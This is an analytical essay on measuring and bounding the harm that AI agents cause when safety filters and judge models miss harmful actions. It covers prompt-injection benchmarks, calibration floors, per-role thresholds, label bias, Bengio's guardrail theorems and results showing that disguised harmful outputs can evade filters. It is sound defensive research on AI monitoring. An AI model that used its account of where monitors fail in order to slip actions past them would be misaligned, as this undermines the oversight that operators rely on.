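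*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses 30 dangerous driving situations to explain the difference between verifying a fixed warning system and tuning one. A fixed system that catches all 30 has not shown a miss rate below 5% with high confidence. The binomial upper limit is 9.5%, and a system that misses 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. Conformal prediction, the broader family of methods that includes conformal risk control, can still use 30 situations to tune a system with a 5% guarantee. That guarantee covers the tuning procedure on average over random draws of situations, and does not transfer to a particular system that happened to pass.

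Reporting only the best of several filters makes this worse. Suppose a vendor tries ten filters on separate sets of 30 harmful cases, and each filter has a true miss rate of 10%. The chance that at least one catches all 30 is about 35%. A buyer who sees only that filter's perfect score would have no reason to doubt it, and neither the binomial limit nor the conformal guarantee would apply.

The guarantee an operator needs depends on how they will use it. An insurer that covers many companies could rely on the average, provided that each company calibrates separately and a low miss rate at one can offset a high one at another. If all the companies bought the same calibrated filter, they would all depend on one calibration, and their miss rates would not offset each other in this way. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about drivers. The guarantee can reassure an individual driver who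 seldom meets more than one dangerous situation, but it is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because several failures may occur together.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the conformal method needs far fewer cases. They compare it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that needs 600 cases to support a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence and nearly 15,000 to support 1%. But for a filter that misses nothing, the exact binomial formula needs only 59 cases for 5% and 299 for 1%. The conformal method needs 19 and 99, about a third as many as this best ordinary test. That reduction is still useful when cases are expensive to collect, but it comes from accepting a weaker guarantee.

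*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) divides earlier methods for setting thresholds into those that limit the average loss and those that limit the loss with a stated high probability. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give a high-probability version for agents. They choose the least strict threshold whose Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the miss rate stays within the target, and prove that the limit remains valid when the same cases are used to search for the threshold. The operator can then be 95% confident that the particular filter chosen has a miss rate within the target. With 60 harmful commitments and a 5% target, only a threshold with no misses qualifies, so the threshold moves from the third-lowest score to the lowest and the filter blocks more harmless commitments.

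### Calibration on AgentDojo

Ray's test of 23 judges used this kind of calibration, and a 5% target made every judge block everything. The 35 harmful instructions were attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. The judges received only the text of each instruction, without the surrounding tool calls. Ray repeatedly split the cases in half, set each judge's threshold on one half and measured its errors on the other.

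The floor fully explains the result at the 5% target, so that result is no evidence of how good or bad the judges were. Half of the 35 harmful cases is 17 or 18, which gives a floor of 5.6% or 5.3%. Both are above 5%, so even a nearly perfect judge would have had to block everything. With 19 cases, a threshold would have been possible, and with all 35 the floor would have been 2.8%.

But the floor does not explain why Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the harmless requests at the 10% target, with an interval from 66% to 90%. Its threshold was the lowest score among the 17 or 18 harmful cases. If Ray had used all 35 cases for the 5% target, the threshold would have been the lowest score among all 35, which is no higher than the lowest in either half. So even without the small-sample problem, Gemma-2-9B would have blocked at least 78% of the harmless requests.

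Randomising the filter's decisions would not have helped much either. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning system based only on how a new case ranks among T dangerous ones must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T) × the target miss rate. For 17 cases and a 5% target, that minimum is 10%. The filter could use the lowest of the 17 scores as its threshold 90% of the time and block every request the other 10%, which gives an average miss rate of 0.9/18, or 5%. With Gemma-2-9B's scores, this filter would still block about 80% of harmless requests.

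Harmful cases that receive low scores cause the filter to flag many ordinary requests. If the threshold is the lowest harmful score, one harmful instruction that looks innocent is enough to lower it into the range of ordinary requests. Ray notes that several of the attackers' low-scoring goals contain no sign that an attacker wrote them. A request to send a payment may be proper if it comes from the user and theft if it comes from anyone else, and the judges did not receive the context needed to tell which.

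Results on other data support this explanation. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, where the harmful cases were easier to recognise, a judge with 7 billion parameters met the 10% target while blocking 3% of harmless calls. A weaker judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of them, and one with half a billion blocked them all. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their set-ups, using about 50 dangerous situations in most experiments. Their driving system used the predicted distance to other cars, which evidently separates danger from safety much better than a language model's assessment of a short instruction.

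Ray tested four target miss rates on each of the 23 judges, for 92 combinations. The measured miss rate was at or below the target every time, which is what conformal risk control should achieve on average. But 24 combinations blocked everything, and in another 42 the upper limit on the miss rate was above the target. For Gemma-2-9B at the 20% target, for instance, the measured miss rate was 13.8% but the upper limit was 26.4%. Only the remaining 26 combinations both allowed some actions and had an upper limit within the target.

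### Why pooled rates mislead

Pooling harmful cases across classes gives a larger sample but bounds only the overall miss rate. Suppose the office agent's operator tests 299 harmful proposals in the proportions in which the agent makes them, and the filter catches them all. The overall miss rate is then at most 1% with 95% confidence. But about 269 of the cases are record edits, 27 are payments and only 3 are outside commitments. With three cases, the operator can only show that the miss rate for commitments is at most 63%, which bounds expected loss at about $632,000 a month.

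Even if the overall miss rate were known to be exactly 1%, the filter could still miss every harmful commitment. A 1% rate means an average of 1.11 misses a month, and harmful commitments average only one a month.

Rahman and colleagues call this effect the concentration gap and measure it inside individual tool calls. They sort each call's fields into roles, such as "target" for the recipient or account, "credential" for a password or key, and "content" for text such as the body of an email. A violation occurs when untrusted material changes a field against the user's intent. For example, the body of an email may properly reflect what the agent has read, but a web page should not determine where a payment goes.

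A role's contribution to the overall violation rate is its share of the fields times its own violation rate. This contribution can't exceed the overall rate, so the role's own rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by its share. In Rahman and colleagues' data, target fields make up about 12% of all fields. With an overall limit of 1%, the violation rate in target fields could therefore reach about 8% if all the violations were there.

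The experiments produced similar failures. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions, the filter for a GPT-4o-mini agent had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, well within its 10% budget, but let through every attacked target field. Setting a separate threshold for each role reduced the violation rate in target fields to 0%. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, violations occurred in 10.5% of target fields under the same overall budget, and separate thresholds again reduced this to 0%.

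These violation rates are not quite miss rates, because they also count fields that nobody attacked. Like the share that *CORA* controls, they therefore fall when attacks become rarer. If attackers interfered with only 1% of target fields, a filter that let through every attack would still meet a 1% budget. In the AgentDojo tests, attackers interfered with between 85% and 94% of target fields, so the distinction made little difference. For ordinary use, Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which gives a rate that does not depend on how common attacks are. That rate is closer to the miss rate in the bound on expected loss, and an operator can combine it with a separate estimate of exposure.

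When tests find no violations, the report should still give an upper limit on the violation rate. In one set of tests with a 1% budget for target fields, Rahman and colleagues observed no violations but reported upper limits of up to 2.1%, so the test data alone could not confirm the 1% budget in every case. The claim that the filter meets this budget depends on the calibration theorem and its assumption of exchangeability.

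Separate thresholds prevent harm, but agents complete considerably fewer tasks. Rahman and colleagues applied different filters to recorded AgentDojo runs from six models. Without a filter, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of runs and the agents completed 35.1% of tasks. When the filter rejected every flagged call, a single threshold for all fields reduced successful attacks to 6.0% and task completion to 27.4%. Role-specific thresholds stopped all the attacks but reduced task completion to 9.9%. Replacing suspicious values with trusted ones where possible, instead of rejecting the call, raised task completion to 25.2%. The filtered results are estimates, since the agents in the recorded runs could not respond to the filter.

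Some roles are too rare to have a threshold of their own. Credential fields appeared between 0 and 22 times in each calibration set. The average floor ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B. Limiting the miss rate to 1% with 95% confidence requires about 300 credential fields. All six models together supplied about 91, enough for a limit of roughly 3%.

Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with the other high-risk roles, targets and commands. The pool is large enough for a 1% guarantee, but only on its average. For GPT-4o, credentials accounted for 8 to 22 of about 500 pooled calibration fields. By the same division as before, a 1% rate for the whole pool could coexist with a 23% to 62% rate for credentials. The filter let through no credential violations in the tests, which Rahman and colleagues describe as an empirical result and not a certificate.

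A filter's name also doesn't reliably show which harms it can catch. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available filter trained to recognise harmful content. It missed 15% of the harmful cases among the 60 labelled tool calls and 46% of the attackers' goals from AgentDojo, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% on both. An operator who used the first figure for the second kind of harm would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of about three.

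The office agent's operator therefore needs a separate test for each class, and can choose how to divide the effort. With 60 harmful cases in each class and no misses, the limit on each miss rate is 4.9% and the bound on expected loss is about $52,000 a month, of which commitments account for $48,700. If the operator shifts most of the 180 cases to commitments, the expensive class, and tests 19 record edits, 29 payments and 132 commitments, again with no misses, the bound falls to about $30,000. The limit for record edits rises to 14.6%, but this adds less than $2,000 to the bound because each missed edit costs little.

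To have 95% confidence in all three limits at once, the operator can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which requires 98.3% confidence in each. Rahman and colleagues found that more elaborate divisions gave no improvement. With 60 cases per class, the equal division raises each limit from 4.9% to 6.6% and the total bound from $52,000 to about $71,000.

### Very low miss rates

Reducing the bound for commitments to $1,000 a month, the same as for the agent's other two classes, requires a miss rate of 0.1%. To verify that rate, the filter must catch 2,995 harmful commitments without a miss. Each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many cases, and a single miss raises the number required by more than half.

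Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold for aircraft of one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets this threshold, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot feasibly verify such low failure rates for software in general. They also argued that running several separately written programs together does not avoid the problem, because nobody can verify by testing that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

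Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no strong beliefs about a system and watches it run for a long time without failure should give only about even odds that it will run that long again without failure. If all miss rates for the office agent's filter seemed equally plausible at first, then after it blocks 60 commitments in a row, the chance that it will also block the next 60 is 61/121, or just over 50%.

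He and colleagues respond by recommending that developers prove a system's remaining risk is below some threshold, then lower the threshold as the system and the evidence improve. They consider it impractical to prove that a system such as a self-driving car is safe in every situation, because its surroundings are too complex. This gradual approach seems a sensible way to organise the work, but it does not reduce the number of cases needed to support any particular threshold.

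Prior evidence can reduce that number. Suppose the operator in the invented example has good reason before the test to be 90% sure that the filter misses at most 0.1% of harmful commitments. If the miss rate is higher than that, the operator has no idea what it is, and so assumes the rate that would make the expected loss highest. After 60 cases without a miss, the average miss rate is at most about 0.16%, and the bound for commitments is about $1,600 a month, compared with $48,700 from the 60 cases alone. With 50% initial confidence, the bound is about $5,600.

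Most of that improvement comes from the initial belief, so the belief needs its own evidence. An operator might have such evidence for a written rule, such as one that blocks any quote below a fixed price, because engineers can inspect the code and prove that it enforces the rule. Evidence is much harder to find for a model judge, because nobody can yet inspect a language model and work out which harmful commitments it will miss. Good results on other kinds of harm are weak evidence, as Llama Guard's two miss rates show. The operator will usually have to rely on the test cases for the judge that checks the most expensive class of harm.

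## Residual bias that more testing does not remove

Even a test with thousands of cases can give the wrong miss rate. Adding cases reduces sampling error, the chance difference between the result of one test and the result that endless testing of the same kind would give. Four times as many cases typically halve it. But if the cases or their labels differ systematically from the harmful actions that the agent really proposes, endless testing would still settle on the wrong number. The gap that would remain is the residual bias:

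measured rate − true rate = sampling error + residual bias

Confidence limits cover only sampling error. If the hypothetical office agent's filter blocks 299 harmful commitments in a row, the 95% upper limit of 1% on its miss rate applies to commitments like those 299, and depends on how the labellers interpreted "harmful".

### Where the bias comes from

A harmful action counts towards the measured miss rate only if a labeller recognises it as harmful. Suppose the office agent sends a quote with a harmful clause that fixes the price for five years. A labeller who checks only the price and the delivery date marks the quote harmless, so when the filter allows it, the test records a correct decision. Testing a thousand similar quotes, labelled the same way, would repeat the error.

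In their 2024 paper on bounding harm from individual actions, Bengio and colleagues illustrate this problem with two theories. In the first, the label is "harmful" whenever harm occurs, and in the second, whenever somebody records harm. As long as the records are right, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data cannot change their relative plausibility. Once somebody fails to record a harm, the second theory fits better. A filter that learns from such labels gets better at predicting what people will record.

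A test set can also omit whole kinds of harm. It may include wrong prices and impossible delivery dates but no quote that promises a customer exclusive rights. The resulting error is present from the first day of deployment, even if conditions never change.

A test set is also biased if it contains only cases that an earlier filter flagged, because it leaves out everything that filter missed. A new filter may miss the same cases, particularly if its makers trained it on the earlier filter's decisions. Anthropic's 52 cases for Claude Code have a milder form of this bias, because an employee or a later review had already flagged each one.

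Finally, testers can disagree about what counts as a miss. Some filters can answer "review" as well as "allow" or "block", and how a tester scores "review" can change which of two filters looks better. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of 100 harmful commitments, allows 1 and refers 9 to a human. Its miss rate is 1% if the human always stops those 9 and 10% if the human always approves them. More test cases would make both figures more precise without showing which one to use. An operator can settle this by measuring how often human reviewers approve harmful commitments, or can use the higher figure.

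### Correcting for unrecognised harm

Let u be the share of true harms that the test leaves out, either because labellers do not recognise them or because nobody included that kind. The filter misses the remaining share, 1 − u, at the measured rate m. In the worst case, it misses everything that the test left out. Therefore:

True miss rate ≤ (1 − u) × m + u

With a measured rate of 1% and u = 2%, the true rate could be as high as 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or 2.98%. This nearly triples the office agent's monthly bound for outside commitments, from $10,000 to $29,800.

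The exposure rate also needs correcting if it comes from the same labellers. If they find one harmful commitment a month and miss 2% of all harmful ones, the true number is 1/0.98, or about 1.02 a month. This raises the bound further, to $30,400.

The table shows how unrecognised harm limits the value of a larger test. The dollar figures are monthly bounds for the invented agent's outside commitments, without the exposure correction.

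| Harmful cases, none missed | 95% limit on recognised harm | Bound if u = 0 | Bound if u = 0.5% | Bound if u = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | $48,700 | $53,500 | $67,700 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $10,000 | $15,000 | $29,800 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | $100 | $5,100 | $20,100 |

With u = 2%, no number of cases can bring the bound below $20,000. After the first few hundred cases, the operator would do better to spend money on finding unrecognised harms.

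The same formula covers test cases chosen by an earlier filter. If every case is a harmful commitment that the earlier filter blocked, u is that filter's miss rate. If the earlier filter missed 10% of harmful commitments, a new filter that misses 1% of the test cases could have a true miss rate of 10.9%.

The assumption that the filter misses all unrecognised harm is often close to the truth. If the filter treats these harms like harmless actions, it blocks them only at its false-alarm rate, so a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate misses 99% of them. A filter with a higher false-alarm rate misses fewer. Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of harmless instructions in Ray's test, so by the same reasoning it would miss only 22% of unrecognised harms, and the corrected miss rate in the example would be 1.42% instead of 2.98%. This reasoning fails if the unrecognised harms look more innocent than ordinary actions,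 as they might if somebody designed them to.

### Estimating the unrecognised share

An operator can estimate u by planting harmful commitments among the cases that labellers review. If the labellers recognise all of 149 planted cases, the operator can be 95% confident that they overlook at most 2% of similar harms. The result does not cover kinds of harm that the people who planted the cases did not think of.

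Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same log. One finds 50 harmful commitments, the other finds 40, and 38 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 40 / 38, or 52.6. Together they found 52, so they missed about 0.6, or 1.2% of the total. But if neither reviewer knows that a five-year price clause is dangerous, both will miss every such clause, and the estimate will be too low. A lawyer and a sales manager would probably make a better pair than two lawyers.

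The operator can also review actual losses, such as customer disputes and audit findings, and calculate the share that came from kinds of harm the test left out. This share tends to overstate u, because unrecognised harms get past the filter more easily than others, so the estimate is conservative. A precise estimate also requires many losses. If 1 of 50 losses came from an untested kind, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is 9.1%. The invented company expects about one loss from outside commitments every eight years and would go bankrupt long before recording 50.

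None of these methods can find a harm that nobody has imagined and that nobody notices afterwards. The operator has to state an assumption about that part of u and show how the bound changes with that assumption.

Tests are only spot checks, so Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* suggests estimating the risk of each query or answer as it arises and rejecting those that are too risky.

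### Filters that estimate a probability of harm

Suppose a filter allows an action only if its estimated probability of harm is below a threshold t, and the estimate is never more than b too low. Then each allowed action's true probability of harm is at most t + b, and the expected number of harms over N allowed actions is at most N × (t + b).

With a threshold of t = 0.0001 and 1,000 actions, perfect estimates would give a bound of 0.1 harms. If the estimates can be too low by 0.001, the bound is 1.1 harms. For the office agent's 1,000 monthly commitments, with a loss cap of $1 million each, this raises the bound from $100,000 to $1.1 million. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because the bound is still about 1 harm when t is close to zero.

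This bound requires neither an exposure rate nor a miss rate, which makes it attractive when the operator does not know what the agent will propose. Its weak point is b. For expected loss, b only needs to limit the average underestimate across the allowed actions, but the filter allows actions with low estimates, and those estimates are more likely than others to be too low. Suppose every proposal has a true harm probability of 0.001, and the filter estimates 0.002 for half of them and 0 for the other half. The average error over all proposals is zero, but the filter allows only the proposals it estimated at 0, and each of those estimates is too low by 0.001.

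Published measurements suggest that b is far larger than 0.001 for current model judges. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group predictions by estimated probability and average the gaps between each group's mean estimate and its observed frequency. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several widely used filters, including three versions of Llama Guard, tended to be overconfident. On a set of adversarial prompts, the original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 69.3%, and the best of three standard corrections reduced it only to 58.7%.

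Newer filters are better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best-calibrated filter, LLaDA-Guard, had an average calibration error of 0.0875. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate at separating safe from unsafe content, but their probabilities were less reliable. A low miss rate at one threshold is therefore weak evidence that a filter's probabilities are right.

Even a calibration error of 0.0875 is almost 90 times the b in the example, but b could be smaller or larger than the calibration error, which combines overestimates with underestimates and averages over the whole range of predictions. Calibration error is also too coarse for rare harms. *ProbGuard* (2026), which trains a filter to output calibrated risk estimates, measures calibration in ten groups of equal width. The lowest group covers estimates from 0 to 0.1, a range a thousand times wider than the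 threshold in the example. *Safety Reconstructed* also counts errors made with more than 90% confidence, but a filter with a threshold of 0.0001 needs to be right when it is more than 99.99% confident.

An operator could instead measure harm among the allowed actions directly. By the same arithmetic as for exposure, the operator would need 29,956 consecutive harmless allowed actions to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate among them is below 0.0001. Collecting that many of the invented agent's commitments would take about two and a half years. The result would again depend on the labellers recognising every harm.

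### Bounding harm one action at a time

Bengio and colleagues (2024) try to replace this measurement with a theorem. They assume that one of the filter's theories about the world is true, but that nobody knows which. The highest harm estimate from any of the theories is then always at least as high as the true theory's estimate, whereas a majority vote could overrule the true theory. But a large set of theories will usually include one that predicts disaster from any action, so the filter has to exclude implausible theories while keeping the true one.

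The rule described earlier, which picks the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, is valid only after enough independent observations, and the theorem does not give the number. An agent's actions change what it observes next, so the paper also gives a rule for data that depend on earlier data:

1. Rank the theories by their posterior probability, meaning their plausibility after taking the data into account.
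2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Reject the action if any theory still on the list gives it a harm probability above the threshold.

The theorem also uses δ, the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and the prior, the probability assigned to a theory before seeing any data. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate on the list is at least the true harm probability for every action at every time.

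The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior does not rise on average. The probability that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory's posterior stays above α, which is enough to keep the theory on the list.

The filter's harm estimate and its guarantee can both depend heavily on α. In an invented example, the office agent proposes a quote and the filter has three theories. The first has a posterior of 90% and gives a harm probability of 0.01%. The second has a posterior of 9% and gives 0.1%. The third, that the price list is out of date, has a posterior of 1% and gives 50%. With α = 0.5%, all three stay on the list, so the highest estimate is 50% and the filter blocks the quote. With α = 5%, the third theory drops out and the highest estimate is 0.1%. For a guarantee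 with 95% confidence, α = 0.5% requires the true theory to have had a prior above 10%. With α = 5%, the prior would have to be above 100%, so that guarantee is impossible.

The expected loss also depends on δ, the probability that the guarantee fails. If it fails, every allowed action could be harmful, so the expected number of harms over N commitments is at most N × (t + δ). With 1,000 commitments, t = 0.0001 and δ = 5%, this bound is about 50 harms. Reducing it to 0.2 requires δ = 0.0001, and α must then be less than a ten-thousandth of the true theory's prior.

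The paper tests the rules on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if a reward exceeds a set level, which counts as an explosion. Over 10,000 episodes, the filter rejected almost everything when α was very small. When α was close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the rule performed much like a simpler filter that averages over all theories.

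With a large α, the filter's estimate was at or above the true harm probability more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. Even a filter given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

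### The disinterested predictor

These rules assume that the filter can calculate the posterior exactly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose training a system they call Scientist AI to explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be checking agents' actions. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor gives a formal safety argument for this design.

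Training pushes the predictor towards the posterior for a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. This is meant to prevent one kind of error, in which the predictor understates harm in a coordinated way that helps bring about some outcome.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. The paper argues that the share is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, the filter might have to make 100 wrong decisions about each of 100 users for a chatbot to gradually damage their mental health. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000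 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper offers this figure only as an illustration.

This argument would remove one possible cause of residual bias, but it does not give an operator a value for b. The paper says that neither number in the product can be computed directly in practice. It suggests searching for dangerous predictors with similar training error, which could refute the claim that they are rare but could not confirm it. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain no sign that five-year price clauses are dangerous, a perfectly honest predictor will underestimate their risk. Describing harm as needing many coordinated mistakes also fits the office agent's commitments poorly, because one wrong decision can cost $1 million.

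The filter's rule also limits the relative increase in the odds of harm, while a loss bound depends on the absolute increase in probability. Suppose the filter allows any answer that less than doubles the odds. An allowed answer then adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the probability of harm if that probability would otherwise be 1 in 10,000, but can add almost 1 in 100 if it would otherwise be 1 in 100.

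Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of the same disaster by 1% and the increases compounded, the odds would grow about 21,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. The paper therefore treats the safety of the whole deployment as a separate condition that someone has to check or assume.

### Priors, approximation and the definition of harm

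The most basic objection is that nobody can know whether the true theory is among those the filter considers. The 2024 paper argues that if it is not, the posterior will still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, provided the data are independent. This is only partly reassuring, because a theory can fit nearly all the data and still be badly wrong about a rare harm. The 2026 paper allows any theory that people can express in natural language, mathematics or code, and favours shorter ones. This makes it more plausible that the true theory is included, but it also gives most theories a very small prior probability. If a theory takes 100 bits to write down, a typical prior of this kind gives it a probability of around 1 in 10^30. α would have to be smaller still, and the list could then include many far-fetched theories that predict disaster.

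Critics can also object that exact Bayesian calculation is impossible for theories of any realistic size. Bengio replies that neural networks can learn to approximate it and that the approximation can improve with more computing power, even without more data. If the estimate's maximum error is known, the 2026 paper lowers the filter's threshold by that amount as a safety margin. This works only when the maximum error is smaller than the threshold. With t = 0.0001 and an error of up to 0.001, the filter would accept only estimates below −0.0009, so it would block everything. The paper also warns that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may remain overconfident on some rare queries, which could include those where an error would cause the greatest loss.

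The definition of harm is harder to settle. Both papers treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, so an operator would need a separate event and loss cap for each harm class. The definition can be in ordinary language, and the filter can consider several readings of it, so a plausible harmful reading raises the estimate. The 2026 paper leaves the choice of definition to people and argues that it does not need to be perfect, because it affects only the filter and the safety analysis. But an imperfect definition is a serious limitation for an operator who wants to bound losses. If the definition covers wrong prices but not exclusive rights, a promise of exclusive rights can cost the company $1 million without raising the estimated risk.

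The gap between actual and recorded harm has a partial remedy. If α is small enough, both theories stay on the filter's list until the records first fail. A filter that counts tampering with the records as harm can then try to prevent the first case of tampering. This remedy does not work for harms that the records never covered.

### Is there a floor under the remaining harm?

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider safety training that makes harmful outputs less likely but never impossible, combined with a filter that queries the model at most q times for each prompt and selects an output. They argue that, for any fixed q, the share of harmful outputs cannot fall below some positive number.

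If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability p, all q samples are harmful with probability p^q, in which case a filter that must choose one of them has no safe choice. The rest of the argument relies on harm that is hard to detect. One proof sketch uses cryptography to construct models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can reliably identify. Another gives a lower bound proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harm and m is the number of statistical queries.

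*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives the background for the cryptographic argument. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that nobody can solve faster than a set time. Under this assumption, an attacker can disguise harmful prompts to a specially constructed model so that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from innocent ones. The paper acknowledges that this model may behave in contrived ways.

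Dutt and colleagues tested language models with several kinds of filter, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, many of them about cybersecurity. The table shows the share of answers labelled harmful under the filter that samples several answers and picks the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
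| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret these results as a plateau above zero. For the largest model, however, the rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, and they did not test more than 64. Their theory does not predict a plateau either. It gives a floor for a fixed number of queries, and both p^q (for any p below 1) and d/m shrink towards zero as that number grows.

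The number of queries is probably not the main reason for the remaining harm. If every LLaMA answer had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 samples would be harmful about one time in a million, yet 28% of the selected answers were harmful. Either the model answers some prompts harmfully nearly every time, or the risk score often fails to identify the safe answer. The failures that Dutt and colleagues describe fit the second explanation at least in part, since many of the remaining answers presented harmful content as education or gave usable instructions along with a disclaimer. Dutt and colleagues also acknowledge labelling harm by keywords and similar patterns, without human evaluation, so some of the measured floor could be residual bias in the labels.

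Unlike these filters, an agent's filter can block the action and select nothing. A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so the floor cannot apply to it. The cryptographic argument also does not apply to a written rule such as a payment cap, because the filter can read the amount.

The hardness results are more relevant when the harm depends on something the filter cannot work out in time. A coding agent might propose a long script whose effects are clear only after it has run, or the office agent might propose a contract whose price depends on a complicated formula. The operator could have the filter block everything it cannot analyse, but this would also stop many harmless scripts and contracts. For agents, a floor on the miss rate therefore makes sense only at a given false-alarm rate. If the judge in the invented example cannot get its miss rate for harmful commitments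 below 1% without blocking too many honest quotes, the bound for that class stays at $10,000 a month unless the operator reduces the number of commitments, the exposure rate or the loss cap.

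## Caps on the loss in each class

Lowering a loss cap can be easier than improving the judge, because software can limit the size of a payment without checking whether it is harmful. The hypothetical office agent's caps of $200 for record edits, $5,000 for payments and $1 million for outside commitments are so far assumptions. The bound on expected loss can fail if a harmful action that the judge misses costs more than the cap for its class.

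### When the filter misses the costly actions

The average loss over all harmful actions is too low an estimate when the filter misses the expensive ones, as the earlier example of two missed frauds showed, and too high when it misses the cheap ones. In another invented example, the office agent proposes 100 harmful commitments. Ninety would cost $10,000 each and ten would cost $500,000 each, so the average is $59,000. Two filters each miss five of the 100 commitments.

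| | Filter A misses five cheap ones | Filter B misses five expensive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Misses × average cost | $295,000 | $295,000 |
| Actual loss | $50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Misses × $1 million cap | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The average overstates filter A's loss about sixfold and understates filter B's more than eightfold. The cap gives a valid upper bound for both, though a very loose one for filter A.

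The size of the error depends on the correlation ρ between an action's cost and whether the filter misses it. If σ is the standard deviation of the costs and m is the miss rate, then:

Average cost of a missed action = average cost of a harmful action + ρ × σ × √((1 − m)/m)

The square root is 4.4 at a 5% miss rate and 9.9 at 1%, so a weak correlation matters more when the miss rate is lower. In the example, σ is $147,000. With a 1% miss rate and a correlation of only 0.1, the average missed commitment would cost about $205,000, three and a half times the overall average. An operator would need several hundred harmful cases with known costs to detect a correlation that weak.

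There are reasons to expect some correlation. A fraudster seeking a large payment has more reason to disguise it than a clerk has to disguise a duplicate invoice. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors of chat prompts caught 1.1 to 6.4 times as large a share of the requests the model refuses as of those it answers.

There is less evidence from agents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the worst action in each run on a seven-level scale, from no harm to a chain of increasingly harmful actions. On office tasks from AgentDojo, marking untrusted text, a defence called spotlighting, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but runs at the two worst levels rose from one to three out of 50. Chance could easily produce that rise, so it is weak evidence that spotlighting makes the remaining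 attacks worse. If the change were real, though, the success rate alone would not reveal it.

Lenders have studied a similar problem. *Two Models of Stochastic Loss Given Default* (2012) cites research that found a correlation of 0.75 between yearly default rates and loss rates in the United States. From this, the research inferred that forecasts of portfolio losses could be up to 30% too low. The operator of a new agent has no comparable record to estimate a correction from.

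A true maximum makes the correction unnecessary, because it is at least as high as the cost of every missed action. Narrower classes can reduce how much the maximum overstates the loss. Suppose nine of the invented agent's ten harmful payments a month are below $500. If software separates payments below $500 from larger ones, the bound for payments falls from $1,000 to $190 a month (9 × 2% × $500 + 1 × 2% × $5,000). The operator must then verify the 2% miss rate separately for each group.

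### Three kinds of cap

Some caps are built into the system, such as a transfer limit, a quota on quotes, a permission that an employee can revoke, or a backup. These limit the harm itself, but some of them depend on people noticing a problem in time. A backup limits the loss from a bad edit only if someone notices the damage before the system overwrites the last good copy. Revoking a permission stops only future actions. If the office agent could make one $5,000 payment a minute and an employee took an hour to revoke its access, the company could lose $300,000.

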